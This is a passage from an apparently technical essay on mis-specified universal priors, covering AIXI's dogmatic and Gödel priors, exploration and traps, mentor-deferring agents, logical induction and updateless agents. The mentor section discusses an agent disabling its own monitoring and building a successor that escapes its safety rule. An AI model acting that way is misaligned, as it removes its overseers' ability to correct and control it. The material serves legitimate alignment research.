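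Some programs are also much rarer in the training data than a designer would like. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that only about 0.02% of uniformly sampled programs printed anything they considered interesting. At that rate, about 13,000 of the 64 million training sequences would be interesting. If the designer cares only about those sequences, C is about 5,000. With an η of 0.01, the bound on the excess error is then about 78, compared with 0.007 for the average over all programs.

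Grau-Moya and colleagues raised the share of interesting outputs to 2.5%, a 137-fold increase, by choosing each instruction with probabilities that depended on the previous two. They proved that such a change preserves universality as long as every program keeps a positive probability, because the new distribution is the universal prior of some other machine. That guarantee is enough for an exact mixture, but for a network the sampling probabilities also determine which sources the training data cover well. They had not yet retrained their networks on the improved data when they published the paper.

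Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested how much the choice of programs matters. One network wrote programs and another learned to predict their output. The first earned rewards for programs that extended what the second had recently learned. For comparison, they trained networks on programs drawn from a fixed universal prior in the same language. Each had a budget of up to 34 billion tokens. Neither method used natural data to adjust the networks' weights, although the researchers used samples of web text and DNA to help choose the training settings. On text, images and audio, the networks trained on the fixed prior improved much more slowly with additional computation. In effect, self-play kept changing the training prior. It produced better predictors, but they no longer approximate a mixture that anybody wrote down in advance.

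### Does good prediction show that a network is close to the mixture?

Networks often predict well on data very unlike their training data, which suggests that typical errors are much smaller than the worst case. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random strings through neural networks with random weights and trained a Transformer on the output. Without further training, it predicted all six of his simple test datasets better than chance. On some, it also beat a model based on the frequencies of short patterns, and it improved with size. On others, the pattern model predicted better, even though Bloem had generated some of that data by rules that allow better predictions. Genewein and colleagues report that a language model trained only on text compressed images to 48.0% of their original size, while PNG compressed them to 61.7%.

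But good predictions don't show that a network weights programs as a universal prior does. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that any sufficiently general predictor will exploit visible regularities, so success is compatible with Solomonoff's method but isn't evidence of that method in particular. Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff's theory will explain why deep networks generalise. Young and Witbrock suggest that Transformers may be closer to mixtures over simpler machines with a small, fixed memory. If so, the problem would include missing hypotheses, for which no finite C exists, as well as inaccurate weights.

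A network trained on finite data may also give zero probability to something that didn't occur in its sample, which makes η infinite. In Li and Teng's example, a learner has to choose between "always 0" and a coin that lands on 1 a quarter of the time, when the true coin is fair. If all m training tosses are 0s, it picks "always 0", and its log loss at the next 1 is infinite. The chance of getting all 0s in training is only 2^(−m), but any positive chance of an infinite loss makes the average loss infinite.

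Li and Teng avoid the infinity by measuring the gap in squared error. The expected average excess is then at most the error due to the network's limited capacity and imperfect training, plus a term that falls exponentially with the number of training sequences. In their proof, however, the rate of that fall depends on the square of the probability of the least likely sequence. For sequences of 256 binary digits under a universal mixture, this probability is at most 2^(−256), so the exponential term begins to fall noticeably only after about 2^511 training sequences. Real networks may well learn faster, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

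### Giving rare sources more weight

The most direct remedy is to train more on the sources that matter. Suppose a designer takes 1% of the training sequences from an important family of sources and the rest from the original mixture. For that family, C is then at most 100, however rare it was before. With an η of 0.01, the excess error is at most about 9 for that family and about 0.03 for the original mixture. Li and Teng offer this as a reason to add real-world data to the output of random programs, and to keep replaying old data when adapting a network to a new task. But the designer must be able to name the family and produce examples of it, which is hardest for situations nobody has thought of.

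Another option is to sort the training sources into categories and measure the gap in each one. If a category's gap is at most η, its average excess error is at most η ln 2, regardless of the category's prior weight. Training can then concentrate on the category with the largest gap. The network doesn't need to be given the category when it makes predictions. The bound still applies only to the average within a category, so a rare source in a large category can have a large excess error unless it gets its own category.

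Li and Teng also consider training to minimise the average of a power p of each sequence's log loss, which penalises a few huge losses more than many small ones. In their bound, this replaces η/w with (η/w)^(1/p) but adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. If η/w is a million, squaring the loss would replace it with about a thousand, and using the fourth power would replace it with about 32. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because η now measures the gap in a different objective and the bound contains an unspecified constant that depends on p. But this method doesn't require anyone to identify the rare sources in advance.

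### Where the stakes are concentrated

Like the earlier limits on total log loss, these bounds can hold even when one prediction is disastrous. A wrong answer about whether a reactor valve is open adds at most 2 to the squared error, far less than the total from a million guesses about digits nobody uses.

The average guarantee has the same weakness. An η of 0.001 bits allows the AI to replace one certain and correct prediction with a coin toss in one sequence out of a thousand. If that prediction concerns the valve and a thousand plants use the AI, it will be guessing at one of them on average. The training objective doesn't steer errors away from such predictions, because log loss gives a digit about a valve the same weight as any other digit. A designer who knows which predictions are critical can give them extra weight in training or test them separately. For the remaining predictions,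 a small η limits how often they go badly wrong, but not how much harm each failure does.

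## Does a slightly wrong prior still give good actions?

A change to the prior that adds fewer than eight bits to a predictor's total loss can make an agent act badly forever. This is because a predictor sees the next digit even when it guessed wrong, while an agent sees only what follows the action it chose and may never learn what other actions would have led to.

### AIXI and the actions it never tries

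Hutter's AIXI, the standard model of an agent with a universal prior, interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis ν is now a program that reads the agent's actions and gives probabilities for what the agent will receive. The mixture of all such programs is

ξ(observations and rewards ‖ actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(observations and rewards ‖ actions)

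The double bar separates the hypotheses' predictions from the actions, which the agent supplies. AIXI calculates every policy's expected future reward under this mixture, giving later rewards less weight, and takes the best policy's next action. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, although AIXI doesn't earn the most in every environment. AIXI explores when it expects exploration to increase its future reward, and stops once it is certain enough.

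Suppose an agent has two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent thinks the right one has a 10% chance of always giving 1 and a 90% chance of always giving nothing. A patient agent will try the right lever, because it loses only 0.5 once if the lever gives nothing, but gains an extra 0.5 at every later step if the lever gives 1. Now suppose the agent also thinks that if the right lever gives nothing, pulling it will permanently jam the left one. Trying the right lever then has an expected reward of 0.1 per step, compared with 0.5 for staying with the left. The agent never tries it, however patient it is, so it never updates its 10% estimate. If the right lever would have always given 1, the agent loses half of its possible reward forever.

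Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take may stay wrong.

No universal prior avoids this completely. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), goes through a proof by Laurent Orseau. In Orseau's environment, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other leads down a path with a long stretch of zero rewards. AIXI eventually stops exploring that path. If the environment then changes so that the path leads to a reward of 1, AIXI never finds out. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. The effect isn't clearly a fault in the prior, since a sensible designer might also have stopped exploring.

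### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's main example is harder to excuse. They pick any computable policy π, such as "always output 0", and construct a world ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. From the agent's first departure onwards, ν pays a reward of zero for ever. They then define a new mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

It gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is still a universal prior. (The weights add up to less than one, which the definition allows.)

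With ε = 0.01, the punishing world has weight 0.5 and the ordinary mixture has weight 0.005. The new prior therefore gives every outcome at least 1/200 of the probability that ξ gave it. For a predictor, the change increases total log loss by at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, over any amount of data.

ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees as long as it obeys π. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same number, and belief in the punishing world stays at 0.5/0.505, or about 99%, however many steps the agent takes. The agent's predictions along this path are the same as they would be under ξ, so it can't discover the fault through a failed prediction.

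Obeying has the same expected value V in both worlds. Disobeying is worth 0 in the punishing world and at most 1 in the ordinary one, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore obeys whenever V is greater than 0.01. If "always output 0" earns 0.02 per step and another policy would earn 1, AIXI still outputs 0 forever.

The earlier 2δ guarantee still holds, but it is useful only when the two priors are close in total variation under every policy. Here they differ by about 99% over what happens after a departure. If the punishing world had a weight of only 0.1%, the agent would refuse only departures that improved its expected reward by less than about a tenth of a percent. The dogmatic prior is close to the ordinary one in bits, and that kind of closeness protects predictors.

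Leike and Hutter apply the construction to a task in which the agent earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly. Let π be a policy that gets every third digit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI also gets only a third right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this result. Once it knows that π's next answer is wrong, it expects no reward for following π, so the threat of zero reward for deviating doesn't deter it.

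A commenter on the forum post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* considered using that escape deliberately, with an agent that outputs only "I am stupid". If its operators kept giving it no reward, its expected reward from obeying would fall below ε and it would try something else. But if ε were 2^(−30), which adds at most 31 bits to a predictor's loss, the operators would have to bring the expected reward below about one billionth. The commenter pointed out that an occasional accidental reward, from a cosmic ray for example, could keep it above that level.

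### The indifference prior and the Gödel prior

Under Leike and Hutter's indifference prior, every policy has the same expected reward. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about its first m steps. The universal machine reads the first m bits of any program as a key. At each step it flips the agent's action if the next key bit is 1, then passes the result to the rest of the program. Under the prior, each key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the environment in effect receives a random action whatever the agent does. The agent can't learn to predict the flips, because the key bits used so far carry no information about the next one. AIXI's behaviour therefore depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

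This example is less worrying than the dogmatic prior. Every program on the machine is longer than m bits, so a predictor on the same machine would have no useful guarantee for its first m digits either. The theorem also no longer applies if the agent lives longer than m steps.

The Gödel prior, from Leike's thesis, is aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl searches through proofs up to a fixed length for programs that provably never overestimate the reward their policies will earn. At each step it runs the programs it has found and follows the policy of the one with the highest estimate. Leike has the proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and modifies the universal machine. At step k, the new machine first spends k steps searching for a contradiction in those axioms. If it finds one, it reports a value of 2, which is impossible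 because values never exceed 1. Otherwise it behaves like the old machine.

If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds and the two machines behave identically. But Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore can't prove that the impossible report will never appear. No program passes its test, whatever limits the designer sets on proof length and computing time, so AIXItl has no policy to follow.

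Leike's thesis lists upper bounds on the translators between each bad machine and an ordinary machine U:

| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on U | Bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, for m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic, for policy π and threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(the axioms) + a constant | 0 |

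K(U) is the length of U's shortest interpreter for itself. The right-hand column limits how much a predictor could lose by moving from U to the bad machine. For a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 it is only seven bits. (The thesis gives the punishing worlds 99% of the weight and the ordinary ones 1%, which is slightly cheaper than the 2015 version.)

The zero for the Gödel prior is the oddest entry. The two definitions assign the same probability to everything, so a designer who compared the written prior with the genuine one number by number would find no mis-specification, yet one of the definitions paralyses the agent. The paralysis comes from requiring proofs about the definition, and Leike shows that one can approximate AIXI more simply, with limited computation and no proofs.

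### No invariance theorem for agents

Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. For any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI's expected reward nearly the same as that policy's in every environment. Changing the universal Turing machine that defines the prior can therefore make AIXI closely imitate almost any agent, including one that does nothing.

The result can also be stated in terms of Legg-Hutter intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. If AIXI uses a different universal prior from the measure, it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. So if the measure uses the designer's real prior and AIXI uses the written one, AIXI may be almost worthless by the designer's own standards,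 even though its prior is universal.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property, an older defence of AIXI, doesn't favour it over any other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any policy and any rival, Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which, once the two first differ, the policy receives a reward of 1 forever and the rival receives 0 forever.

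### Making the agent explore

The natural remedy is to make the agent try actions that look bad under its prior. Leike studies Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior at ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred is a world without the punishment. The agent then follows the best policy for that world, and if it disobeys π and receives any reward, its belief in the punishing worlds drops to zero. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in any environment to which the prior gives a positive weight. This happens whichever machine is chosen, though the choice affects how long it takes.

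Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, get a similar result from the simpler rule of acting at random a fixed fraction of the time. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its own future reward for each action without modelling the world. They also apply the rule to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions, and replace an earlier proof that relied on unjustified assumptions. Both results require the agent's hypotheses to include the truth about both itself and its surroundings. If AIQI discounts rewards by 1% per step and the designer will accept an eventual shortfall of 0.1, one random action in 10,000 is enough.

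That rate is modest, but the random choices never stop. If one of ten available actions is always fatal, a random choice will select it about once every 100,000 steps. The theorem still holds after such an accident, because every action then earns zero reward. The agent is doing as well as anyone could in its situation, so its shortfall is zero.

Leike calls such irreversible situations traps and concludes that an agent must either fall into them or give up the guarantee, because it can't rule out a large reward inside a trap without entering it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that agents with this guarantee must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including any that destroy them. Exploration is much safer where mistakes are reversible, as in a video game that restarts. Leike proves that if the agent can always recover and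 its discounting meets some mild conditions, the average reward it loses under Thompson sampling goes to zero.

Even harmless exploration can be a waste. In one of Leike's examples, a slot machine has one arm that pays 0.99 and a hundred others. One of those pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one, then needs about 5,000 more pulls to recover what it lost. An agent that cares mainly about the next 50 pulls would do better to stay with the arm that pays 0.99.

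One participant in the forum discussion hoped to find a minimum exploration rate that would work for ordinary priors. Another replied with an example in which two physical theories fit all the evidence so far, and an experiment would tell them apart but would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable that theory is, so no exploration rate is right for every prior. This seems logically correct to me, but some rates may still work well where the worst outcome is tolerable.

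AIXI stands outside the environment it reasons about. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead describe embedded agents, which treat themselves as part of the world and so predict their own actions as well as their observations. In an appendix they acknowledge that a dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from converging on the best actions, and that exploration such as Thompson sampling helps. Under their central theorem for embedded agents, if the agents' hypotheses include the truth, each agent's policy ends up nearly optimal according to its own beliefs. An obedient agent with a dogmatic prior already meets that standard, so the theorem doesn't remove the problem. Kim and Lee's agents, which never stop exploring, end up with nearly the best response to what the other agents actually do.

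### A protected learning phase

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed in the same forum discussion that humans should do the exploring. During an initial learning phase, an operator would override the agent's controls and force it to produce various outputs. This works on the simplest dogmatic prior, whose punishing world gives zero reward after any departure from π, because one forced departure followed by a reward rules that world out. Kosoy expected all universal priors to converge after a long enough phase, but granted that the phase would have to be extremely long for a ridiculous prior.

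Another commenter asked how the operator would know when to stop. Suppose the prior gives a large weight to a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No operator will test that during training. A dogma can also predict that departures from it will be punished only after the learning phase ends, in which case nothing the operator does during that phase gives evidence against it.

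The commenter argued more broadly that a learning phase is unnecessary with a good prior, which already leads the agent to explore sensibly, and may not fix the errors in a bad one. The phase would be useful for priors in between, which reliably become good after a known amount of forced exploration, but nobody in the discussion could specify such a class. Kosoy answered that even a perfect formula would need a learning phase, because an AI that hasn't yet worked out the formula's consequences is in effect using a different prior. That is a good reason to have the phase, but it doesn't determine how long the phase should be.

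### Choosing a natural machine

Several commenters doubted that the problem would arise unless someone designed a language to cause it. One suggested using an ordinary programming language, such as C++, with no strange additions. There is a reasonable argument for this. On an ordinary machine, a program for the punishing world has to describe the real world, the policy π and the punishment. If the last two take 50 bits, the punishing world starts with about 2^(−50) of the real world's weight. That ratio stays fixed while the agent obeys π, but it is so small that the agent would forgo only improvements smaller than about one part in 10^15. Equally short programs that reward disobedience would partly offset even this effect.

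This reasoning covers one punishing world at a time. Nobody in the discussion had a proof for all of them together, and the commenters who shared the instinct said so. There is also no agreed definition of a natural machine. A machine with a simple dogma would pass the short-translator test, as the grue machine did, even in the two-way form that Leike and Hutter consider. If π is "always output 0", the dogmatic machine needs only a few bits more than an ordinary interpreter in one direction and seven bits in the other.

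Putting existing knowledge before the data removed the grue machine's bias, but that doesn't help here either. A record of what happened to others who broke the rule can't refute the hypothesis that only this agent will be punished for breaking it. A designer would have to inspect the machine for rules about the agent's own actions. That looks feasible with an ordinary programming language, but a neural network trained to imitate a universal prior may have no such rules to read.

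### Deferring to mentors

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent leaves exploration to trusted mentors, who may be human operators or other AI systems. It normally maximises expected reward under its universal prior, which allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L, even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a good run, the agent therefore has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose, hence the name "Golden Handcuffs". At each step t, it hands control to a mentor for a while with probability t^(−1/3), and it also defers whenever its own expected value falls to −1 or below.

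Their capability theorem says that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. The number of steps at which it falls noticeably short, out of the first T, grows hardly faster than T^(2/3). The bound depends on the prior weight of the true world only through its logarithm, as in prediction. The same is true of the expected number of times the agent defers out of caution, which is at most

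L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the true world's weight and γ is the discount factor. With L = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, each extra bit in the description of the true world adds at most about 69,000 steps. The 7.6 bits of the dogmatic prior would add about 530,000, which is a lot, but AIXI never recovers from them at all. Mentors thus restore much of the insensitivity that agents had lost, provided that the prior includes the true world and that some mentor is willing to break the dogma.

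The random handovers are more frequent than the paper's phrase "vanishing frequency" may suggest. After a million steps, with γ = 0.99, a handover starts about once in every 100 steps of independent action and lasts about 230 steps, so a mentor would be in control about 70% of the time. After a trillion steps, a mentor would be in control about 4% of the time.

Safety depends on the prior in a different way. Suppose an event E has never happened, such as the agent disabling its own monitoring. The prior includes a program that copies the real world until E first happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. Nothing the agent has seen counts against this program, just as nothing counted against the punishing world of the dogmatic prior. That world had a huge weight and its punishment was an ordinary reward of zero, whereas this program has a tiny weight and an enormous punishment. If the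 program's probability is 2^(−30), an L of about two billion is enough to bring the expected value down to −1, and a mentor takes over.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never be the first to cause E, as long as

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length of a program that recognises E. The constant C comes from a fixed program on the chosen universal machine. If that program is 100 bits longer on another machine, L has to be about 10^30 times larger, and the bound on cautious deferrals grows by the same factor. The choice of machine therefore has a mild effect on how quickly the agent learns from its mentors, and a potentially overwhelming one on what it takes to keep it safe.

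The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so the rule that stops it from causing a new kind of disaster would stop it from achieving a new kind of success that its mentors couldn't reach. The exact version is uncomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without this rule, and that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

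## What goes wrong when the prior ignores logical facts?

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical fact, so it doesn't allow uncertainty about a digit of pi that nobody has calculated. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace this to one of the theory's basic laws.

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In logic, any statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7". A statement can't be less probable than something that implies it, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. By the same argument, they must be certain of every other mathematical truth.

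No program can meet this standard for all of arithmetic, and it is hard to meet even in finite cases. If a formula with 100 yes-or-no variables is true under every combination of their values, it must get probability one, but checking the combinations one by one takes about 10^30 steps. An AI will therefore be uncertain about long computations, whatever its designer intended. It may not have worked out the probabilities its own prior implies, and that prior may leave out theorems the designer knows. If the AI is updateless, it may keep acting on a mathematical mistake after discovering it.

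### A correct formula that the AI hasn't evaluated

Wei Dai suggested that one might extract "my actual prior" and build it into an AI. Kosoy, arguing for a learning phase, pointed out in reply that even with the right formula, an AI at first uses a different prior in effect. Kosoy described a "logical uncertainty kernel" that blurs the formula's prior, meaning that the AI averages over the values the formula might turn out to have.

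Suppose the formula gives a chemical reaction a 0.1% chance of exploding if a certain calculation ends in 0, and a 99.9% chance if it ends in 1. The calculation ends in 1 but takes a month. Until it finishes, the AI considers both endings equally likely, so it puts the chance of an explosion at 50%. If a safe reaction would earn $10 million and an explosion would cost $5 million, the AI expects to gain $2.5 million and starts the reaction. But because the calculation ends in 1, the expected result under the formula is a loss of almost $5 million.

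A designer who compared the formula with their own beliefs would find no mis-specification. If the agent updates, more computing time removes its uncertainty about the formula's values, so the lasting harm comes from irreversible actions it takes before then. Besides the learning phase, Kosoy had suggested a "fetus" stage in which the AI would think about mathematics without external input. Dai was sceptical, because people learn mathematics while also learning about the world, and thought an agent that couldn't do both at once probably had a fault in its basic design. Kosoy hadn't developed the idea and wasn't sure it was correct, but pointed out that an AI is more fragile than a person in one respect, since it could modify itself in ways that do irreversible damage. A period of pure thought would reduce the uncertainty, but some of the formula's values may take longer to compute than any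 designer would wait.

### Theorems that the designer already knows

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. Suppose an AI starts with a 10% probability that the theorem is false, and can pay $50,000 to search for a counterexample that would win a million-dollar prize. The AI expects a profit of $50,000, while its designer expects to lose the $50,000. A failed search would hardly change the AI's estimate, because a counterexample might involve larger numbers than it tried.

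A written prior can also treat a logical fact as noise. The exact universal prior includes a short program for the digits of pi, so it soon predicts them. In a time-bounded mixture, distant digits may take too long to compute, and the best remaining hypothesis is that each binary digit is a fair coin toss. That is often sensible when one can't finish a calculation. But if the designer has the digits in a file, the AI's log loss will exceed the designer's by one bit per digit, and seeing more digits won't reduce that gap.

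Treating digits as separate coin tosses also ignores connections between them. If two devices print the same unknown digit, the coin-toss hypothesis gives them only a 50% chance of agreeing. This error is easier to correct, since a short program can copy one device's output to the other, and the mixture will favour that program after a few examples. The designer can fix the other omissions by putting the file in front of the AI's data or adding the theorem to its axioms. But a designer can't list every theorem that might matter, and nobody has proved many of them yet, so the AI needs a general method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements.

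### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues provide such a method, called logical induction. They treat every mathematical statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow process of proof adds more theorems each day.

Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a program that reads the price history and places an order, and its computing time on day n may grow only polynomially with n. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

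For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof is published on day 20, the trader has risked $10 and holds shares worth $20, and it then gains another 50 cents a day without risk. A logical inductor can't have such prices. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If at least one of two statements must be true and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 50 cents, and together they are certain to be worth at least $1.

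Some statements refer to their own price, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the statement is true, so a trader would buy it, but at 60 cents it is false, so the trader would sell it. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring that each trader's orders change continuously with the price. Any trader that would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60 must then do neither at some price in between.

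Their algorithm keeps a growing pool of traders, each with a weight and a limit on its losses. On day n, it searches for prices at which the whole pool can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The pool's total gains therefore stay below $1. This means no single trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. If one could, the pool would make unlimited profits too, because it holds a fixed share of that trader and the others can lose only a limited amount. The pool plays much the same role as the universal mixture, with trading strategies in place of hypotheses.

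### What the prices eventually get right

Every price converges, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep profiting by buying at 40 and selling at 60. In the limit, theorems are priced at $1, contradictions are priced at $0, and the prices of all other statements obey the laws of probability.

Prices can also become accurate long before proofs are found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on input n proves it for that input, but may take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n nevertheless approaches $1 as n grows. If it kept falling short, a trader could profit by buying shares and waiting for the proofs. They compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's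 conjectures after checking enough of them.

When no fast program can find a pattern in the facts, the prices approach the right frequencies. If distant decimal digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for later and later digits, as long as there hasn't been time to calculate them. The prices of mutually exclusive answers also approach a total of $1, even while nobody knows which is correct.

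A designer can easily add theorems they already know to a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom produces another logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. A designer could add Fermat's Last Theorem this way without waiting for the market to converge on it.

Logical inductors can also predict observations. One adds a series of new yes-or-no symbols about which the axioms imply nothing, and interprets them as the digits that a device will print. The limiting prices then give a probability P(x) to every string x, and for some fixed C greater than zero,

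P(x) ≥ C × M(x)

where M is the universal prior. The limiting prices therefore dominate the universal prior, and they inherit the bounds on total error that follow from domination.

The universal prior doesn't dominate the limiting prices in return. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and the limiting prices give a positive probability to all of them being true together. If one encodes arithmetical statements as digits, the universal prior gives total probability zero to the complete, consistent sets of answers that agree with those axioms. Otherwise a program could produce such a set at random with positive probability, which is impossible. This rules out taking a universal prior over the truth values of all statements and conditioning it on one more axiom each day. The probability of the axioms seen so far would shrink towards zero, and nothing would guarantee sensible conditional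 probabilities for other statements.

### Why the early prices may be bad

All these guarantees concern the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price is set to zero on the 23rd day, or on any finite number of days. The definition therefore doesn't restrict prices in the first million days, which may include every decision a designer cares about.

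Their particular algorithm doesn't ruin its prices on purpose, but its guarantee for early days is still very weak. The proof implies that the trader in position k on the algorithm's list, with its losses limited to b dollars, can make a total profit of at most

3 × 2^(k + b) dollars

For the 30th trader and a limit of $1, that is about $6.4 billion. If this trader made one cent on each underpriced theorem, it could do so more than 600 billion times. If the list orders programs by length, a 30-bit program may be about the billionth. In ordinary prediction, by comparison, the universal mixture's log loss exceeds that of a 30-bit program by at most 30 bits.

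A designer also can't calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could give, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. One could then test whether any statement has a proof by searching for one while checking whether the price is ever outside a margin after the day given for it. If the statement is a theorem, the search finds a proof. Otherwise, the statement's limiting price is below $1, so the price eventually fails the check. But no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

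Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. In the forum discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, one participant defended it, arguing that efficient analogues should exist for some large and natural class of problems, though nobody knows them yet. That may be true. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way for an agent to estimate whether another agent will cooperate before anyone has a proof. But the existing theorems can't give a designer probabilities that are reliable from the start.

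### A bet on a digit of pi

An agent that updates can recover from a bad prior about logical facts, as long as it avoids irreversible mistakes, but an updateless agent may not. Demski (2024) gives an example of this failure in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*.

A perfectly reliable predictor picks a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, it asks the agent for $100 every week. If the digit is 1, it gives the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been 0. The agent can't calculate the digit at first and gives each value a probability of 1/2.

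| Policy | Result per week if the digit is 0 | Result per week if the digit is 1 | Average under the written prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent chooses to pay. Suppose the digit is 0 and the agent finishes calculating it after ten weeks. It keeps paying, because it judges policies by its original prior, under which each week's payment is still worth $4,950 on average. An agent that updated would lose at most $1,000 in the first ten weeks and then refuse to pay.

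If the designer calculated the digit before building the AI, the designer's prior gives the value 1 a probability of zero. Under that prior, the policy loses $100 a week. If both parties discount later weeks by 0.1% each, the total loss is $100,000, while the same policy is worth $4.95 million under the written prior, which gives a 1 a probability of 1/2. Paying looks worthwhile whenever that probability is above 1/101, so a designer who left even a 1% chance of the wrong digit in the written prior would get the same behaviour.

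If the designer also assigned a probability of 1/2 when choosing the prior, it is less clear that anything has gone wrong. They might agree that paying was the best plan at the time and want the AI to stick to it. Demski suspects that many people would accept this reasoning for a coin toss but feel uneasy after a hundred weekly payments, and more uneasy if the bet is on a digit of pi. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects more strongly that such an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

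### Why an updateless agent depends so heavily on its prior

An updateless agent does use evidence. It will usually follow a policy that depends on what it observes, such as carrying an umbrella when it sees rain. But its prior determines how each piece of evidence should affect its actions, and evidence never reduces the weight a possible world has in determining this.

Demski's example is Lizard World, where lizards reward an agent if its policy elsewhere follows ordinary, updating decision theory. Suppose a program for our world takes 500 bits and a program for Lizard World takes 300. Lizard World then starts with 2^200 times the weight of ours. An agent that updates may be able to rule out Lizard World just by looking around and seeing no lizards. An updateless agent continues to weight rewards in Lizard World 2^200 times as heavily as consequences here. If those rewards depend at all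 on what the agent would do on Earth, they will probably determine what it does here.

Other worlds may reward the opposite behaviour, but the opposing rewards would have to cancel almost exactly, because a remainder of one part in 10^60 would still outweigh everything at stake in our world. The less probable our world is under the prior, the more likely stakes in other worlds are to dominate the decision.

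The invariance theorem therefore offers an updateless agent little of the reassurance it offers a predictor. After a change of universal machine, data correct a predictor's weights, but an updateless agent never corrects its weights, so the change can determine its behaviour forever. Even AIXI with a dogmatic prior kept obeying only because it never saw evidence against the punishing world, whereas an updateless agent can see conclusive evidence against Lizard World and still act for its sake.

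Kosoy made a related point in the exchange with Dai. An updateless agent maximises the sum of

prior(x) × utility(x)

over possible worlds x. Doubling the prior weight of a world and halving all the utilities in it leaves every decision unchanged. A mistake in the prior therefore has the same effect as a mistake in the agent's values, and observations correct it no better.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* adds that updateless decision theorists disagree about when the agent should fix its prior. On the strongest view, the agent should keep the commitments it would have made before it existed, knowing only what pure reason can establish. The post's preferred agent starts with evidential decision theory, which picks the option with the highest expected value given that one takes it. It would use everything it currently knows, including mathematics, to decide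 which commitments to adopt. But if it can modify itself from the moment it is created, it may make its commitments while it knows almost nothing, and the post concedes that the agent could then have many of the same problems.

### Thin priors

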